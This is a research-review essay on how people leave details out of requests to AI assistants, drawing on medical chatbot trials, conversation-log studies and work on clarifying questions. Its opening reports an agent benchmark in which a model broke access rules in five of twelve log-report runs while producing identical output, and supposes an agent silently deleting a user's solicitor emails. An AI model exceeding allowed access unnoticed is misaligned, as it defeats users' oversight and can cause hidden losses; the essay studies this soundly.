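One of the AM-BENCH tasks shows that an agent can break the rules without leaving any trace in its output. The agent had to write a report from a website's access logs. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did this 12 times with two of the harnesses, six times with the full request and six times with the ambiguous constraint. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the access rules. The researchers found the violations because they had a record of every action.

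Ordinary users rarely have such a record, or a reason to read it. Suppose someone tells an agent to clear out their inbox and doesn't think to tell it to keep everything from their solicitor. The agent empties the inbox and reports that it has finished. The user may discover the loss months later, when they need one of those emails.

Constraints on the result are easier to check than constraints on how the assistant gets there. If an assistant recommends a £900 laptop to someone with £600 to spend, the user can see that the price is too high. But if the assistant deletes, pays for or opens something it shouldn't have, the result may show no trace of it. Users are also likely to check the work against what they asked for, so if they didn't think of a restriction when writing the request, they may not think of it when checking either.

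Yang and colleagues give a formula that helps to show how easily such a failure can escape notice. They wanted to know how many outputs, *N*, a developer would have to read to discover an unstated requirement with probability *p*<sub>s</sub>:

*N* = log(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>) / log(1 − *p*<sub>relevant</sub> × *p*<sub>violated</sub> × *p*<sub>noticed</sub>)

The three probabilities being multiplied are that the requirement applies to a given output, that the model violates it when it applies, and that the reader notices the violation. Suppose a requirement applies to 20 percent of outputs, the model violates it half the time, and the reader always notices. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of discovering the requirement must read about 29 outputs. If the reader notices only one violation in ten, the number rises to about 300, while a lay user typically reads one. For the 12 reports,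 the chance of noticing from the output alone was zero, so no amount of reading would have been enough.

This also makes it hard for users to learn from experience. When people see a wrong guess, such as a toast that leaves out the golf, they can get better at judging which details are worth typing. But if an agent breaks a rule and the result looks fine, the user has reason to think the short request was good enough and may leave the rule out again.

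Users can safely leave many everyday restrictions unsaid, either because models follow them by default or because the product asks for permission before it makes a payment or deletes a file. But restrictions that apply only in particular circumstances, such as the one about the solicitor's letters, resemble the conditional requirements that models guessed least well in Yang and colleagues' study.

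Huang and colleagues advise people to state their constraints first, then the result they want, and then the material the agent should use. They base this advice on their results but haven't tested whether it helps. Most people can say roughly what they want done, but listing constraints is harder because they have to imagine what the agent might do along the way, often without knowing which files and accounts it can reach.

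## What happens when people bring medical questions?

Health is the field where researchers can best measure how much of a model's knowledge fails to reach lay users. Doctors can agree beforehand on what a set of symptoms points to, so researchers have a right answer to check against, unlike with a request for a toast or a laptop. Text alone can also provide much of the information needed for a diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of symptom interviews, cites earlier medical research estimating that the patient's own account provides the basis for 75 to 80 percent of diagnoses.

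### The same scenarios with and without a person in between

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill at home and had to decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Each scenario also described the person's lifestyle and medical history and included more detail than necessary, so participants had to work out what mattered.

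The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

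Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
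| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group, who had no chatbot. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48 percent. The groups did not differ significantly on level of care, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

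The models' exam scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got more than 80 percent right while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered correctly.

### How much of the gap does omission explain?

Bean and colleagues' figures don't support blaming the whole gap on symptoms that people left out. Breda and colleagues, however, describe the fall as "largely due to the incomplete or misrepresented information provided by nonexperts", and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), another Google study, gives much the same explanation.

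The three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 68.6 percent of conversations. The drop from 94.9 to 34.5 percent therefore splits into a loss of about 26 points before the model had named a relevant condition and about 34 points afterwards. As a product:

0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.345

When given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. When participants described the case, the models' success rate was 72 percent of that, and participants named a relevant condition half as often as the models mentioned one. If participants had passed on every detail but made no better use of the replies, about 48 percent would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group. If they had described the case as they did but picked up every relevant suggestion, about 69 percent would have named one.

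This division is rough. Omission can't explain all of the 26 points, because some participants gave the model enough information and it misread them, while others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite narrow answers. But omission may explain part of the 34 points, because a model given few details about a pain has reason to offer several possibilities, and the user then has to choose among them.

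Participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the conditions the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct. A general practitioner who worked on the study writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice the right diagnosis or remember it when answering. At least two people seem to have judged the advice by how it sounded; one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

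Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong in individual conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and nine never did. One participant apparently held information back to test the model's suggestions against it.

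The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be the users' fault. If that figure comes from the 16 transcripts, it overstates what they show, since a partial first message isn't the same as a wrong result. The sample of 30 conversations is also small, so the true share of partial first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent.

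In one example from the article, a participant was given a scenario that described gallstones. The participant told the model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but gave too little detail about where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

Another pair of conversations is harder to classify. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. The model told one of them to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the facts a doctor would most want to know. Even without that detail, the first message contained enough to worry a careful reader, and the model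 could have asked how the headache began instead of attributing it to migraine or tension.

What users leave out matters less for the choice of care. Given the full scenario, the models still chose the wrong level in nearly 44 percent of cases, compared with about 57 percent for participants. Most of the participants' errors would presumably have remained even if they had described every symptom.

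Since the participants weren't ill, they may have taken less care than someone in pain would. They also had their symptoms written out for them, whereas a real patient has to notice a symptom before mentioning it. It's hard to say which difference matters more, and replacing the participants with a language model doesn't help settle it. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason to be careful when using simulated users to estimate how much harm omissions do.

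### What people tell a chatbot about their own health

In real health conversations, users give some details late, although nobody has counted how often. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines about 11,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which people seemed to be seeking health information for themselves. The researchers worked with two clinicians to list what users do in such conversations. The main categories are giving context, requesting information and managing the conversation, for instance by disagreeing or asking what the chatbot meant. A language model then labelled each of the 25,000 user messages, often with more than one label. For example, someone who lists dizziness, a runny nose and trouble breathing and asks what's wrong has named a main complaint, described other symptoms and asked for a cause.

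Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else. After one such request, the user's next message had a 57 percent chance of containing another. Mental health was an exception, because people often began by describing their problem. Messages were short, averaging 24 tokens, and 55 percent of conversations ended after one exchange.

The labels make it possible to find people who asked for a diagnosis or treatment and gave the relevant history only afterwards. One user asked how to lower a lab value and, after the chatbot gave recommendations, mentioned that a clinician had called the value "genetic" and said nothing could be done about it. Paruchuri and colleagues found other users who turned down a suggestion because their clinician had already ruled it out. These people knew the missing fact from the start but probably didn't realize it mattered until they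 read an answer that didn't account for it.

People also put their own theories into their questions. About 23 percent of messages asking about treatment were leading questions, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" instead of "What would work for my condition?" Models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, so they can wrongly answer yes to a leading question. Two clinicians reviewed the same 75 leading questions. One thought that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other 28, but both identified only 18 of the same questions (κ is about 0.48). Leading questions can also leave out information, because a person who asks about a named supplement may see no need to describe the symptoms they want to treat.

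Patients may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write a report of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read it, and others believed a chatbot would. The reports for the chatbot were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor, and were less suitable for judging how urgent the case was. The same was true of participants who had the symptoms at the time.

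Twenty-seven characters is four or five words, enough for "it started suddenly today", but that wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one in Bean and colleagues' study. The Würzburg team suggests that people leave out details because they expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular to them. The professionals, by contrast, wrote longer project briefs for an AI than for a colleague, but they were experienced users with plenty of time to write.

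### An assistant that asks first

Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford study, thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write the perfect message. Sayres and colleagues tested how people respond to such questions about their own health problems. They interviewed 33 people in the United States over three rounds, changing the assistant after each round, and then ran a larger comparison.

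In the first round, ten people who wanted to know the cause of their symptoms tried two prototypes. The first answered immediately and also asked questions, while the second asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred the second. One said that it spared her "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give". Another compared it to talking to a doctor and felt more confident because it asked for more information before answering.

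The second round went less smoothly. Eleven people brought a wider range of health questions, including how to manage a condition they knew they had. Six preferred the assistant trained to ask questions, and three preferred ordinary Gemini, which they found comprehensive enough for their needs. Yet only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions. The others moved on to a related topic, asked for more detail or corrected the model. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions" to think about on his own. Sayres and colleagues attribute this to long replies in which the questions appeared in a different place each time.

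In the third round, they always put the questions at the end and tried a layout with the answer in a separate column on the right. Six people preferred two columns and four preferred one.

In the final study, 130 people used both the question-asking assistant, now with two columns, and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, with at least three minutes on each. The assistant's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 87.7 percent of conversations, compared with 8.0 percent for Gemini. People used more of their messages to answer questions when talking to the assistant, while with Gemini they more often asked for further detail, changed the subject or stopped early.

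When participants compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one that asked questions on helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its replies and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal or which assistant they would choose for a future question.

That last result makes the preference look weaker. An assistant that asks questions will almost inevitably score higher on the relevance of its questions than one that hardly ever asks any. If people found it more helpful overall, more of them would probably also want to use it next time. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the change of layout may also explain part of the difference. The study measured what people thought of the conversation, so it can't show whether they got better medical information.

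### Does asking make the answers more accurate?

Breda and colleagues' study supplies that measurement, with people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini, assigned at random:

- a basic version that left it to the user to decide what to say
- one that asked a fixed list of standard medical questions, in at most six turns
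- one that covered the same ground but could skip whatever was irrelevant
- one that chose its own questions and gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn
- one that chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end

The standard questions cover where the problem is, when it began, how bad it is, what it feels like, how often it comes, what makes it better or worse, and what risks the person already has. Participants later reported what a health professional had diagnosed, and the researchers counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five.

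All four versions that asked questions beat the basic one, by an average of 27.57 percent. The two that used standard questions were right in 77.5 percent of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were right in 72.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users evidently had useful information that they didn't offer until the chatbot asked. The version that gave provisional answers along the way also beat the basic one, so an assistant doesn't have to withhold its answer while it asks questions.

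Selection could have pushed this result either way. Some 40,000 people enrolled, but only about a third completed a conversation, and only 1,228 also reported a usable diagnosis. If long interviews drove impatient people away, the groups that faced questions would contain more careful people, which could exaggerate the benefit of asking. The researchers also left out conversations too thin to support any diagnosis. If the basic version produced more of those, the real benefit is larger than reported. Fitbit users who volunteer for a study are also probably comfortable with apps. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that in an urgent-care clinic where an AI interviewed patients before their appointments, about 7 percent of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems, and many needed help to get started.

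Breda and colleagues did not test whether people picked the right diagnosis from a list of five that contained it, the step where Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most accuracy. Asking questions gives the model missing information about the patient, but it does not by itself help the patient recognise the best suggestion.

Another Google experiment suggests that users' opinions are a poor guide to medical quality. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults prepared for a doctor's appointment using either an assistant or a chatbot that ran on the same model. The assistant gathered their medical background in a structured way, while the chatbot had minimal instructions. The assistant's conversations fitted the patient's health context in 98.9 percent of cases and the chatbot's in 90.4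 percent. But clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' own ratings. The preferences in Sayres and colleagues' study therefore can't replace a check on accuracy.

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and none of these studies uses newer models to repeat their comparison. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Follow-up questions could recover some of what users leave out, if users notice and answer them.

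Tests run without lay users show that newer systems make some errors that are not caused by users leaving things out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 complete cases written by clinicians. The service recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested five leading models and found that the test's rigid format affected their answers. It also points out that whoever writes such a case has already decided which symptoms to include. It does not conclude that natural conversation would fix the errors. In *Clinical accuracy,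 safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on patients' questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 did best of the three models but still sometimes underrated urgent cases.

### How far do the findings carry beyond health?

Even within health, the effect of an assistant's questions depends on what the person wants to know. In Sayres and colleagues' final study, people who wanted to know the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the question-asking assistant and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini. People with other health questions, such as what a keto diet involves, averaged 3.43 and 4.44 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Most everyday requests are more like the keto question. In the interviews, people who preferred ordinary Gemini also tended to have questions that didn't need narrowing down.

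Patients know from past consultations to expect questions from a doctor, and some bring that experience to a chatbot. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people. Six were anxious about leaving out a key detail when they described symptoms. Four drew on past visits to a clinic, and older participants used their clinical notes to decide what to include. Someone who wants help with a letter to their landlord has usually had no such practice and may see four questions in a row as an obstacle, though testing that would require evidence from outside health.

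Medicine also has a standard set of questions, and in Breda and colleagues' study that set worked at least as well as questions the model generated during the conversation. Few other tasks have such a set, because the facts an assistant needs vary so much from task to task. Medical questions can also lead towards an answer because a symptom has a cause whether or not the patient knows it, but questions can't do that for a user whose goal is still unformed.

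The habit of waiting to be asked probably carries over to AI assistants. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people about what they tell AI assistants across a range of tasks. One participant explained, "I tell people when they ask." The assistants never asked, so participants mentioned a disability only when they thought the task required it. A hard-of-hearing participant saw no reason to mention their hearing in a text chat, and was also wary of giving out personal information. An assistant that asked would get more information from people like these, but some would prefer not to share it.

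Bean and colleagues' participants had trouble choosing among suggestions, and this trouble is likely to be at least as common outside medicine. The participants did little better than chance even though they had a written scenario to check each suggestion against. A user who asks for a laptop recommendation and gets five faces a similar choice, often without having decided what the laptop is for.

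## What do users do after a poor answer, and do they learn to ask better?

A user who asks for laptop recommendations and gets five unsuitable ones can explain what is wrong with them, rephrase the request, or give up. About half of the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied contained visible friction, and in 78.7 percent of those (about 39 percent of all conversations) the user actively tried to get past it. In the other conversations with friction, users changed the subject, complained without saying what was wrong, or briefly told Claude to fix the problem.

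### The ways people respond

Shao and colleagues sorted these responses using a scheme from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The scheme, based on earlier research into grounding, has three groups. Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding, disambiguating acts check whether there is one, and advancing acts continue the conversation on the assumption that there isn't.

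| Response | Group | What the user might do after seeing five laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct repair | Addressing | Correct the misunderstanding: "No, I meant under £600" |
| Reformulation | Addressing | Ask for the same thing in other words: "Which laptop should I buy?" |
| Restart | Addressing | Open a new chat and ask again |
| Clarification | Disambiguating | Ask "What do you mean by entry-level?" |
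| Follow-up | Advancing | Ask "Does the second one come in silver?" |
| Acknowledgment | Advancing | Write "OK, I see" |

Shao and colleagues added a category for users who drop the subject. Anthropic's tool grouped similar responses, and the researchers assigned each group to a category by hand. Users made a direct repair in 49.7 percent of the conversations with friction and reformulated their request in 22.3 percent.

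Only 0.8 percent restarted, but that figure excludes people who started again in a new chat. Shaikh and colleagues looked for restarts across separate chats in WildChat. They counted a conversation as a restart if it began by correcting or rewording a request the same user had made in the previous 30 minutes, and 10.7 percent of conversations met that definition. Some of those users may have wanted another version without being dissatisfied with the first. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people who write stories with chatbots, describes how WildChat users explore a story by editing the same basic prompt in different directions, and those edits could be counted as restarts.

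### Which responses work

Shao and colleagues also had the model judge whether friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. This happened in 67.1 percent of cases where users asked a disambiguating question and 61.8 percent of those where they made a direct repair. Some narrower strategies did better still:

- challenging the model's reasoning (81.5 percent)
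- asking for a simpler answer (80.3 percent)
- correcting a factual error (76.8 percent)

Reformulating a request was more often unproductive. When users changed only the language of the request, the outcome was unproductive in 19.8 percent of cases, compared with 40.4 percent when they reformulated a request after the removal of an image. This makes sense if the original request lacked a detail, because "Which laptop should I buy?" contains no more about the user's budget than "recommend a laptop" does. Similarly, in an earlier study of student programmers, replacing wrong terms with the right ones rarely helped, while prompts that contained every necessary fact usually worked.

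The comparison is rough. A clarifying question from the user almost always produces some clarification, and the definition of a productive outcome includes clarification. People who challenge the model's reasoning probably know more about the subject than people who don't, so they might have done better whatever they typed. The categories also overlap. One group of direct repairs consists of users who pasted in text that Claude couldn't reach, and one group of reformulations includes users who did the same after a link failed.

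Problems also tend to follow one another. Shaikh and colleagues estimated that in WildChat the chance of a user's message being an addressing act was 12 percent at the start of a conversation, but 30 percent if the user's previous message had been one. In logs from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. Failed repairs could explain this, since models often build on their own earlier mistakes. Hard requests could also explain it, since they would produce several corrections in a row even if each one helped a little.

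Across the two logs, users spent about 23 percent of their messages correcting or rewording something. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, the figure was about 7 percent. The tasks differed, so the chatbots may not deserve all the blame. (The paper divides the 23 percent into 18 for repairs and 5 for reformulations. It also states that restarts, at 10.7 percent, were more common than repairs, so those two figures may be the wrong way round.)

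### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* reports very different results. Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof used language models to check 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, and the models flagged 62,557. The user gave no sign of noticing in 79 percent of the flagged conversations, reacted in 12 percent, and reacted to some problems but missed others in 9 percent.

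The three most common patterns each outnumbered all the failures that users reacted to:

- the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed
- the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that nobody objects
- the "confidence trap", in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it

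One would expect a silent mismatch when an assistant guesses a missing detail wrongly. For example, if it assumes that a letter to a landlord is about repairs, the letter may be so well written that the user changes one line and sends it.

The 79 percent depends heavily on conversations with a single exchange, which made up 63 percent of the sample. In those conversations, the user's only message came before the answer, so they had no chance to object to it. Potts and Sudhof reply that invisible failures are still common in longer conversations, where they make up 50 percent of failures. That is a substantial share, but the two percentages also imply that most invisible failures come from single exchanges. Suppose all failures in single exchanges are invisible, and let *x* be their share of all failures:

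*x* + 0.5 × (1 − *x*) = 0.79

This gives *x* = 0.58, so single exchanges would account for nearly three quarters (0.58 / 0.79) of the invisible failures. Some of these users had surely given up, but others may have been satisfied.

The models' standard for failure was also demanding. One warning sign was answering an unclear request without asking a clarifying question, so a poem could count against the chatbot even if the user who asked for it liked it. The models flagged this sign in 39.5 percent of a sample of 2,000 WildChat answers, but their labels matched only a little more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.21).

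Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer the same 2,000 requests, and the failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. They report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The test suggests that newer models fail less often on this kind of request, but no user saw the new answers, so it can't show whether people have become better at noticing failures.

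### How both findings can be true

The two headline figures, 78.7 and 79 percent, are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other, though they seem to. Shao and colleagues looked at what users did next in conversations where there were already visible signs of trouble. Potts and Sudhof started with every answer that a model judged to be a failure, and checked whether the user reacted at all. Suppose 100 people get bad advice about laptops, and 80 close the window while 20 object. Then 80 percent of the failures are invisible, even though everyone who visibly ran into trouble did something about it.

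This doesn't remove the whole difference. Users took active steps in about 39 percent of all conversations on Claude, but reacted to a failure in only about 13 percent of all conversations in the WildChat sample. The Claude conversations were longer, averaging 6.5 turns even for trivial tasks, so users had more opportunities to object. They also took place in spring 2026, at least two years after the WildChat ones, and used much newer models. People using a free, anonymous chatbot may have had less reason to persist than people who had chosen Claude and, in some cases, paid for it. Friction is also a broader category than failure, since a round of clarification counts as friction even if it ends well.

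Users' reactions vary widely even within WildChat. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a Claude model rate how skilfully the user worked with the chatbot. Removing two large batches of near-identical prompts left 20,969 conversations. The most fluent conversations contained failures more often than the least fluent (64 percent against 24 percent), partly because their tasks were harder. But 59 percent of the failures in the most fluent conversations were visible, compared with 12 percent in the least fluent.

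Potts and Sudhof conclude that skilled users notice problems and push back, while novices accept what they are given. The method partly builds in this conclusion, because the model rated fluency from the conversation itself. Refining an answer over several messages raised a user's rating, and passively accepting it lowered the rating. A message objecting to a bad answer therefore both makes the failure visible and raises the user's fluency rating. An expert who asks one precise question and leaves has little chance to earn a high rating.

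### Revising a piece of writing

Users sometimes follow up for reasons other than a poor first answer. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied what people did after their first request in writing sessions on Bing Copilot and WildChat. They used a statistical method to find behaviors that tend to occur together, and found that a small number of patterns explained most of the variation. Users revised their requests, explored the text, asked questions, adjusted the style or added new content. What they did was related to what they were writing.

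Users who add new content seem to be supplying a missing detail, and those who adjust the style may be supplying a missing preference. Revising the request itself is harder to interpret. If someone asks for a complaint to their landlord, reads it and then asks for something friendlier, they may have wanted a friendly letter all along, or they may just as easily have discovered this by reading an angry one. In the second case, they couldn't have written a better first prompt, and the draft served the same purpose as a clarifying question.

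Shao and colleagues found that the most common response among Claude users was also to rework its output substantially. This was the main way they used it in 46 percent of conversations about trivial tasks and 60 percent of those about consequential ones, such as work that affects people outside the user's organisation. They rejected the output outright in only 1 to 2 percent of conversations, however consequential the task.

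Writers may be less likely than programmers to object when an answer misses the point. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found that silent mismatches were particularly associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development. Users can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a story can read well even if it isn't what they wanted.

### Do individuals get better with practice?

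If people learn from poor answers, their later requests should be better than their earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson tested this by following individual Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the users would be new. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last.

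People changed very little. The complexity of their messages, measured by average sentence length, rose by 6 to 10 percent. The share of conversations in which a model judged the task complete rose by 0 to 2 percent. That label mostly reflects how concrete the user's task was, so by this measure requests became barely more concrete over as much as six months.

Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much over the same period. Hicke and Tomlinson traced this to people who began using Copilot later in the period. They wrote longer sentences from the start, which raised the average even though existing users stayed much the same. A company that looked only at its monthly averages could easily conclude, mistakenly, that its users were learning.

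Light and heavy users differed from each other by about ten times as much as individual users changed. But heavy users already wrote longer sentences and had more tasks marked as complete when they started. So the fact that experienced users write better prompts doesn't show that experience taught them to. People who write that way may get more out of a chatbot and keep using it, while others stop.

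The number of different purposes and subjects that users brought to Copilot also fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent between the first and last parts of their use. They seem to have found a few things it was good for and kept using it for those.

### Habits that form in a few conversations

A study of WildChat suggests that people settle on a way of phrasing requests almost immediately. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users. They separated each request from the wording around it, such as "Can you help me" or "Please", and counted how many distinct types of each a person had used by their *i*-th conversation. For the 2,032 long-term users, these formulas fit the averages closely:

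types of request ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

Users kept finding new things to ask for but went on asking in the same few ways. By the twentieth conversation, the average user had made about 14 types of request but had used only three or four types of wording, more than two of which had appeared by the fifth conversation. Users didn't converge on a shared style either, so there was no sign that everyone eventually discovered a best way to phrase a request.

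Early wording strongly predicted later wording. Long-term users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. This must be partly because some people are more polite than others. The researchers tried to account for that by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also a fixed fact about that user, so the model can't properly separate a habit formed in the first few chats from one the user already had. The researchers caution that their data can't establish causes.

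Users' wording habits could loosen when the model changed. In the study, 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The wording of their first GPT-4 conversations differed from what they had used just before the switch about as much as a new user's early messages differ from each other.

None of this shows directly whether people supply more of what the assistant needs, since a user can write "please" every time and still vary how much they say about their budget. *Show or Tell?*, an earlier study by the same researchers, is more relevant because it looked at context as well as wording. Zhu and colleagues compared long-term users' first requests with their twentieth. The first were mostly bare requests, or two requests strung together. By the twentieth, people more often combined a request with context.

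This study is the best evidence that people learn to say more, but it counts pasted text as context, which is an important weakness. Someone who first asks for poems and later asks for summaries of pasted articles has added much more context without getting better at explaining what they want. The study also covers only people who kept using the service, and the models changed during the period.

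### Will people learn to prompt?

There is little evidence that people left to learn on their own specify their requests better as they get used to AI. Their habits form within a few conversations, and months of further use change them only slightly. Potts and Sudhof's fluency ratings of conversations are consistent with this, as the most fluent group was small in 2023 and no larger in 2025, while the least fluent group grew.

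One reason may be that chatbots give users so little feedback on their prompts. Zhu and colleagues point out that a flawed prompt usually still gets an acceptable answer, so users can't tell that a better prompt would have got a better one. A user who gets five plausible laptops from a chatbot isn't forced to try again, as they would be if a search engine returned nothing.

These studies have limits. The Copilot data come from 2024 and cover at most six months per person. Sentence length is a crude measure of how well a request is specified, and averages would hide any improvement by some people if others got lazier. WildChat's internet addresses are an unreliable way to identify people, so an apparent change in one user's habits could come from a flatmate on the same connection. Copilot's account logins and cookies are much more reliable, although they too can mix people up when a household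 shares a computer. The logs also mostly show people teaching themselves, and don't measure how much a lesson in prompting would help.

Users may also learn to leave more unsaid. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Prompts became more fragmentary and less polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the system to work out what they mean. The two samples don't follow the same people, so newcomers could account for the change, as they did on Copilot.

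This could fit with the drift towards more context. A user who pastes in an error message with no instruction has still supplied plenty of context, and a good model will usually guess correctly that they want the error fixed. That user learns that they can leave some things for the model to infer. But the same habit would serve them badly when they want help choosing a laptop, because the model can't infer their budget from the request.

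## When do clarifying questions help, and when do they annoy or mislead?

People don't seem to learn to write fuller requests just by using a chatbot, so the assistant may have to ask for the missing details. A clarifying question takes the user's time, and it helps only if the user can answer it and the answer changes the result. The oldest evidence on how people respond to these questions comes from web search and online shopping, where researchers tested them before ChatGPT existed.

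### How many questions people will answer

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested a shopping system that works like the game Twenty Questions. Each participant chose a category of Amazon products and read the description of one product, which the researchers had picked at random. The description then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether certain features were relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, they saw pictures of the sixteen products the system ranked as most likely, and they could stop at any time.

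The system always chose the question that came closest to splitting the remaining possibilities in half. If every split is even and every answer is right, seven questions can single out one product among 128, because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. A wrong answer points the search away from the product. To see how much such mistakes mattered, the researchers ran two versions of the study. In the first, with 53 people, the system ignored participants' answers and used the correct ones from the product description. In the second, with 48 people, it used the participants' answers.

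| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Answers that contradicted the product description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| People who stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| People who stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
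| People who stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| People who found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| People who would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. The 21 comes from the second version, where people answered more questions because their own mistakes had confused the system, not because they were more patient. A third of them stopped out of fatigue. In the first version's exit questionnaire, about half said they would be willing to answer six to ten.

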